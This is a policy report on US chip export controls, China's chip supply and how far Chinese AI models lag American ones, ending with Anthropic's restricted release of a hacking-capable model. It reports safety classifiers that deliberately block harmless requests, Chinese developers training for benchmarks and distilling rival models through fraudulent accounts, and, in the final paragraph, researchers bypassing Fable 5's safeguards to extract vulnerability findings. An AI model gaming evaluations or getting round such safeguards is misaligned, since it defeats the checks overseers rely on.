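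The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer patterns in one step. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each costs around $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

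A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips through multipatterning, which means splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. This takes more machine time, and each extra step can introduce errors that lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, reached mass production at 7 nm in 2018 without EUV.

An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the processor uses it, or the processor sits idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of fine wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world HBM market.

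### What the rules restrict

In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV lithography machines to China. China would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The Dutch manufacturer, ASML, has never sold one there.

Controls on other equipment were weaker at first. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on the Entity List, but set a presumption of denying licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Almost no equipment met that description. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between 14 nm and 10 nm production. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved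 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. The rules of October 2022 went much further and barred American companies from supplying advanced Chinese factories with equipment, spare parts or maintenance. Japan and the Netherlands then adopted similar controls.

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could still buy most HBM legally. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the new rules restricted it across the whole country, with a limit on data transfer of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack. The limit allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict conditions, but excludes everything newer. The rules cover Samsung and SK Hynix because both use American equipment. The rules also restrict more of the tools that factories need for multipatterning and for making HBM.

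The rules still left gaps. Among DUV machines, they covered only those at or above the level of ASML's NXT:2000i, although the older NXT:1980 can also make 7 nm chips. By November 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had not fully matched the American controls. McGuire (2025) told Congress that month, in *Protecting the Foundation*, that advanced Chinese factories could still get tools, components and servicing from US allies.

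### How long a control takes to reach a model

A developer needs roughly 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. By a rough estimate made in 2025, a change in chip controls that year would start to affect Chinese models around 2027. A change in equipment controls would not affect them until about 2030, because a factory must first install the machines, get a production line working and make the chips. A change in memory controls would take effect between those dates.

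It is too early to check either date directly, but earlier controls provide a partial test. The HBM rule was slow to affect production because buyers had time to prepare. The government announced it on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Samsung sent China seven million stacks between those dates. That is enough for more than 850,000 of Huawei's best AI chips of 2025, which is more than the company shipped that year. China's full stockpile came to about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, which would mean the rule took one to two years to cause a real shortage. Any effect on models would follow in 2027 or 2028, which fits the estimate.

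The ban on EUV took longer to matter. In 2019 SMIC could not yet make 7 nm chips even with DUV, so it lost little at first. The limit showed around 2023, once SMIC had mastered 7 nm and its foreign competitors had moved to more advanced chips. An early sign of an effect on models came when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Immature software was probably a large part of the problem, so the failure is weak evidence of the effect of the EUV ban alone.

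Equipment controls therefore seem to take about five years to affect models, but cutting off parts and servicing can work faster. After October 2022, the memory maker YMTC had to abandon plans for an advanced storage chip, perhaps only temporarily. For most other equipment controls, the delay is a serious weakness, because a government that wants more time in 2027 gains almost nothing from a restriction that begins to limit models in 2030.

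### Huawei's phone and SMIC's progress

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. The United States had imposed controls to keep both companies from making chips that advanced. Chinese state media called the phone proof that the sanctions had failed, but Huawei had already sold phones with 7 nm chips in 2018, when TSMC could still make them for it. The controls of 2020 ended that supply. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million for the year.

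SMIC had also started work on 7 nm chips before the strictest controls. It was selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 and had worked on the process behind the phone chip since at least early 2020. It relied on foreign machines throughout. Industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese equipment makers combined could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs.

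Progress since then has been slower than abroad. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that SMIC's newest process packs transistors more tightly but still wastes much more power than foreign ones. According to Epoch AI, it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%.

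### Dies from Taiwan

Much of Huawei's apparent progress in AI chips came from TSMC. A chip does its computing on a piece of silicon called a die, which a manufacturer packages with memory. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced dies for Huawei, but intermediaries ordered them on its behalf. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through one of them, Sophgo, in 2024. In all, Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC for its Ascend line of AI chips.

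Huawei shipped an estimated 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even if every chip had contained two dies, the 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough, ignoring losses in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but its share is uncertain. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year.

The chips Huawei introduced in 2026 suggest that its switch from TSMC to SMIC was difficult. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the new Ascend 950 has less processing power on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield.

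A smaller die is more likely to be free of defects. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−dA), where d is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. SMIC's actual yields for 2026 remain unknown, but these illustrative figures show why Huawei might accept a weaker chip to get more working ones.

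### Output and memory in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most do not use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
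| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. The estimate of smuggled memory is highly speculative, because it relies on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues had forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But Huawei also used its remaining stockpile and designed a chip, the 950PR, that could work with slower memory. The 950PR processes the text of a user's request reasonably well, since that step mostly requires arithmetic. It is less suited to generating an answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

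Patel and colleagues thought that without the memory shortage, Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026, or about four million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, under optimistic assumptions, 12 to 18 million in 2030. On these figures, Huawei would reach four million around 2029, so the HBM rule would have delayed it by roughly three years. This estimate is rough because the five million figure depends on SMIC being able to supply all the dies. More smuggling would shorten the delay, and slower growth in Chinese memory production would lengthen it.

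Sources differ somewhat on whether memory is still the main limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited production as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. Both may be right, because a chip with slower memory needs no HBM but still uses SMIC's production capacity. By using slower memory to get around the HBM shortage, Huawei probably made the shortage of SMIC capacity worse.

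Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. But each gigabyte of memory in Nvidia's chips would support nine times as much computing as a gigabyte in Huawei's, up from about three times. Huawei's older manufacturing process would by then account for more of its disadvantage.

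### A Chinese EUV machine

China has built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, using some parts from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The hardest parts to copy are the extremely precise mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they refer to different milestones.

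| Milestone | Expected date | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Government target, Reuters |
| Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | People close to the project, Reuters |
| Domestic EUV machines available | Probably after 2030 | Epoch AI |
| Commercially viable machine | Doubtful before about 2036 | Experts, Jo |

The last forecast concerns a separate project by the start-up Langdao Silex, examined in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). In October 2026 the company presented an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. Its power of 15 watts is far below what a commercial machine needs, and a light source is only one part of such a machine.

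ASML built its first prototype EUV machine in 2001, and its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers can probably work faster, because they know that the technology works and some of them helped to build it. But even if they made a few chips on a prototype in 2030, they would still have to build many reliable machines and learn to use them in a factory.

China's experience with DUV suggests the same caution. It began producing its own immersion machines only in 2026, for limited commercial deployment (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). By then SMEE, a Shanghai company founded to build lithography machines, had been working on them for more than 20 years.

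### Do controls create their own substitutes?

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to develop technology it can no longer buy. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) says the controls have accelerated Chinese efforts to catch up. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press says Huawei's own executives acknowledge that American policy contributed to the company's rise.

There is good evidence that China responded to the controls by building up its own chip industry. In 2020 the Commerce Department complained that Huawei had reacted to its blacklisting by designing its own replacements for American chips. YMTC had more than 800 employees working full-time to remove American suppliers from its supply chain. China also began offering large signing bonuses to chip experts abroad in 2019, the year it would have received its first EUV machine. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's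 spending on chipmaking equipment grew from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Orders have moved to Chinese factories as well. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly tripled its profit from a year earlier. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes this partly to sanctions that gave SMIC a captive market. SMIC's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from Chinese customers. The state-owned newspaper Global Times says the results support the view that the move to domestic chips is irreversible (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

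These figures do not show how much of the growth the controls caused. The AI boom has raised demand for chips everywhere, and SMIC credited its strong third quarter partly to ordinary components such as controller chips. Huawei's equipment spending is also ambiguous because much of it went to foreign machines while they were still available. A more convincing test would compare Chinese companies that lost access to foreign technology with similar ones that did not.

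China also wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. According to CSIS, self-sufficiency became a matter of national security as well as industrial policy after the United States restricted the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The controls probably sped up a programme that already existed.

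The controls may have caused a delay even if they also sped up China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Suppose, with invented dates, that China could have made a certain chip in 2023 with imported machines. Under a control, it would need until 2040 at its old pace, but extra spending brings the date forward to 2032. The spending cuts the delay from 17 years to nine. The control would cause no delay only if Chinese machines caught up with those China would otherwise have imported.

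They are nowhere near that point. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei depended on dies from TSMC and on foreign memory, and its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. The Global Times reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*). An earlier launch would not by itself provide more memory or denser transistors.

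The critics' argument is stronger for controls on finished chips than for controls on equipment. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market, as Nvidia argues, but withholding chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to serve that market. If the equipment rules are weak, the two kinds of control work against each other, because Chinese companies can spend the extra revenue from the protected market on foreign machines.

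Controls can also direct investment towards technologies that they don't cover. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's older process by stacking layers of circuits. Most of the equipment for bonding two layers is outside the export controls, and China's share of sales at the Dutch supplier Besi rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei has started with small phone chips, which produce little heat and have higher yields. It does not expect to use the method in its AI chips until 2030.

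## How far Chinese models trail, and how much of it the controls explain

The United States restricts China's access to chips and chipmaking machines to stay ahead in AI, so any success should show in how far Chinese models trail American ones. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American models available to the public. The controls probably caused only part of that lag. The evidence fits their having delayed Chinese models by between almost nothing and about six months, and the lower half of that range is more likely.

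### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how much earlier an American model first performed as well as a given Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

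The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

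The measured lag depends heavily on the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems from one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private programming test it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

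The gap also depends on which Chinese model is measured. By Epoch AI's scores, V4 Pro was 8.5 to 10.5 months behind at release, which roughly agrees with CAISI's estimate. But Kimi K2.6, a better model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released four days earlier, was only 5 to 6.5 months behind.

### Why scores and months tell different stories

Comparisons of scores often make the gap look small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

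These figures do not contradict a lag of several months. To turn a gap in scores into a lag, one has to divide it by the speed at which the best models improve:

lag ≈ gap in points / points gained per year at the frontier

Epoch AI's index rose by about six points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year. In May 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the best American model, but progress had been so slow that it still scored below GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five points behind, but American developers had covered those five points in four to five months.

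Score gaps can change quickly. When Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

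The lag in months grew much less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On that index, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measured to 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, the lag would have been only 52 days. This kind of lag always grows between releases and drops when a new model appears, so a figure taken on release day is close to the minimum.

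### The disagreement over Kimi K3

Before Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release on 16 July 2026, some analysts thought the lag had almost disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

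The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. K3 is strong at short programming problems and agentic tasks, which carry 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability. It is the better measure of general capability, but the Artificial Analysis index may be closer to what an ordinary business customer would notice.

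K3's abilities were very uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in a test of building web pages, ahead of every American model, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on a mathematics benchmark where some American models solved nearly 90%.

Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The lag is therefore longer for a government worried about cyberattacks than for a company choosing a programming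 assistant.

All these figures measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. A policymaker may care more about how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American model. By extending the trends on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated this at about 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April 2026. That is twice K3's backward-looking lag, but the forecast depends on both countries' recent trends continuing.

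### The lag before and after the controls tightened

If the controls caused most of the lag, it should have been small before they could affect models and larger afterwards. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for seven models that each set a new Chinese record. It gives the lag as a range when the Chinese model's score falls between those of two successive leading American models.

| Chinese model | Release | Lag on release |
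|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | At least 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 3–4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1–4 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3–4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5–6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4–5 months |

The longest lag, at least 14 months in May 2024, came before the controls could have had much effect. Chinese companies could buy the H800 chip until October 2023, and chips take one to two and a half years to affect models, so the effect of losing access to it would have begun to show between late 2024 and early 2026. The May 2024 lag must therefore have come mostly from other causes, such as a late start and less experience.

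The later controls may still have had an effect. Chinese developers were learning quickly, and without controls the lag might have fallen further. It did rise during 2025, from between one and four months to about seven, which is when the loss of the H800 should have become noticeable. It then fell again, even though the rules had become stricter. Chinese companies were renting more computers abroad by then, which could explain part of the fall.

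The changes are also small compared with the scores' margins of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 extends about two and a half points in each direction, which is two months of progress at the current pace. The timing is therefore only weak evidence about whether the controls had an effect.

### What limits Chinese developers

Some Chinese developers have themselves blamed the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next generation. Such complaints carry some weight, because a company trying to attract customers has little to gain from admitting a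 shortage, but they don't show how many months of delay the shortage caused.

Money is the main alternative explanation. American developers would have more compute even in an open market, because they earn far more and can raise more capital. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. He adds that American developers' revenue attracts talented engineers, including many from China. They come both for the salaries and because American laboratories have more compute.

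The effects of chips, money and talent are hard to separate. A chip shortage limits revenue and drives researchers to better-equipped competitors, so some of the lag that seems to come from a lack of money or talent may be an indirect effect of the controls.

### What the simple model predicts

The formula for a follower's lag gives another estimate, which depends partly on k, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. Wang puts the American compute advantage over China at roughly seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. If k is 8 and the follower's compute doubles every year, the formula predicts a total lag of 14 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or eight months if it falls tenfold.

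Those predictions are at or above the top of the measured range for 2026. Chinese developers seem to have caught up faster than you would expect from their compute alone, unless the benchmarks overstate their models' abilities.

If the controls remove a share c of the compute that Chinese developers would otherwise have had, the ratio without controls would be k(1 − c). The delay is the difference between the two lags:

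delay = ln(1/(1 − c))/ln(g·h)

Dividing this by the total lag removes g and h, the uncertain rates of progress:

share of the lag caused by the controls = ln(1/(1 − c))/ln k

| Compute lost to controls (c) | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 10 | Share of the lag if k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 5% |
| 40% | 3.4 months | 2.0 months | 25% |
| 70% | 8.1 months | 4.8 months | 58% |

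By the end of 2025, the controls had plausibly cut the compute that Chinese companies could use by 10% to 40%. In the model, a loss of that size explains 5% to 25% of the lag, or less than two months of a seven-month lag. The 70% row is closer to the fall in China's share of new chips in 2026, before counting the smuggled chips and rented computers that make up part of the loss. If the November 2026 rule cuts off most of the renting, the loss could rise towards 70%, though the effect on Chinese models would take a year or more to appear.

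The model probably understates some of the harm because it counts only the amount of compute. Chinese developers also lose time when they split work among scattered data centres or adapt their software to Huawei's chips. The model may overstate other effects, because a developer can protect its training runs by serving fewer customers.

### Distillation as a way to catch up

A follower distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and tasks, keeping the best answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. It avoids many of the experiments that the leader needed to find out how to produce such answers. But it has to wait until the stronger model is available, and copying that model's answers is not enough to overtake it.

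American companies say that Chinese competitors have done this on a large scale. In February 2026, according to Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with its Claude models for training. It made similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax. In July, Anthropic urged the US government to tighten export controls, arguing that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese companies close the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it proposes.

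The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that after K3's release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Distillation could help explain why K3 was so uneven. A distilled model learns most on subjects where the stronger model answers freely, and American developers block many requests for help with hacking. Such blocks do not explain K3's weakness in advanced mathematics, however, because the American models do not refuse to discuss it.

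Moonshot replied that K3 improved mainly because of original changes to its architecture, including new ways of handling long texts and of training the model. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the timing of K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot, because it improved on K3 after American companies and security agencies stepped up their measures against distillation in the late summer. A lull of about two months in major Chinese releases before K3.1 Pro had seemed to confirm that Chinese developers depended on distillation.

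Neither reply rules out distillation. A developer can combine an original architecture with training data from someone else's model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it could still benefit from material that Moonshot collected before the measures. The blogger thezvi, who guesses in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, thinks distillation is part of the explanation but far from all of it. That seems the most reasonable reading, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training data came from American models.

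Distillation makes the effect of the chip controls harder to judge because it shortens the lag while the controls lengthen it. To take invented numbers, if a chip shortage added four months to the lag and distillation removed three, the lag would be only one month longer than in an open market. An observer might then conclude that the controls had hardly worked. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), therefore separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. Much of the second part would shrink if American developers slowed down or guarded their models better.

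### Unreleased models and training for the tests

Comparing only public models may understate how far Chinese developers trail. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company did not release a model of similar ability to the public until 9 June. A Chinese model that matched the public one four months after its release would trail Anthropic's internal model by about seven and a half months. American laboratories may also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add another month. Chinese developers also hold models back, but probably for less time.

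Developers can also make a lag look shorter by training for well-known benchmarks. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But the list left out hacking and contained little advanced mathematics, and K3 later did badly in both areas in outside tests. The difference between a two-month lag on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and an eight-month lag on CAISI's may have a similar cause, though a developer can also choose flattering benchmarks without training for them.

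Still, some of the apparent progress is real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that Kimi K3 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful. They also warn against measuring several years of progress with one fixed set of benchmarks. Each benchmark suits the models of its time, and once the best models solve nearly all of it, weaker ones appear to catch up.

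### How much delay the evidence allows

The controls can't have delayed Chinese models by more than the whole lag, unless Chinese developers would have been ahead in an open market, which is unlikely given how much less they earn. On broad measures, the lag in 2026 was about four to eight months. Some of it must have other causes, since Chinese developers were further behind before the controls could affect them. To cause a delay of six months, the controls would have had to remove well over 40% of China's compute or do a lot of harm that the simple model leaves out. The delay could be close to zero if Chinese companies could not have afforded many more chips than they obtained.

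A delay of one to three months fits the compute estimates best, but this is a rough estimate because the compute lost to the controls and the fall in the compute requirement are both very uncertain. Distillation adds another uncertainty, perhaps as large as the delay itself. The estimate also describes only the past. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories. If that happens, it will again be difficult to tell which of the two was responsible.

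### The Soviet computer industry

During the Cold War, Western governments faced the same problem of working out how much of a lag their export controls had caused. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and these restrictions came to cover advanced computers and the equipment to make them. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that IBM had begun delivering in 1965. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries.

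Supporters of the controls could point to the machines and production equipment that Soviet factories had to do without. Others blamed the planned economy, which rewarded factories for meeting output targets and gave them little reason to improve their products or help customers use them. Copying IBM's designs gave Soviet users a large body of existing software, but it also tied the industry to designs that IBM was already replacing.

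China has competing private companies and a much stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union had, so the length of the Soviet lag is a poor guide to what chip controls can achieve. CoCom relaxed its rules on computers in 1990 and dissolved in 1994, but the Soviet Union broke up in between and its computer industry collapsed along with the planned economy, so the end of the controls did not show how much they had mattered.

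## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also gain time by withholding a model it has already built. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations gained between a few weeks and almost eight months, depending on what counts as similar. Companies that owned their code fixed many flaws in that time. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software received far more reports than they could handle, and in November most of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

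### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic was worried about its skill with vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a computer. An attacker has to discover a vulnerability and then develop an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview could do both with little human help.

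According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

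Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, some perhaps without safeguards. Project Glasswing therefore gave Mythos Preview first to organisations whose software many others depend on, since one repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, which made their head start a little longer.

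On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

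### The public version

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers had spent weeks trying to break them. So the safeguards were probably further along on 2 June than that day's announcement implied.

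The new model came in two versions. Approved Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, because a wide margin makes harmful requests harder to disguise. So the public got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks but, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) emphasised, not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold it.

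Three days after the release, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both versions. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everybody, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same ones.

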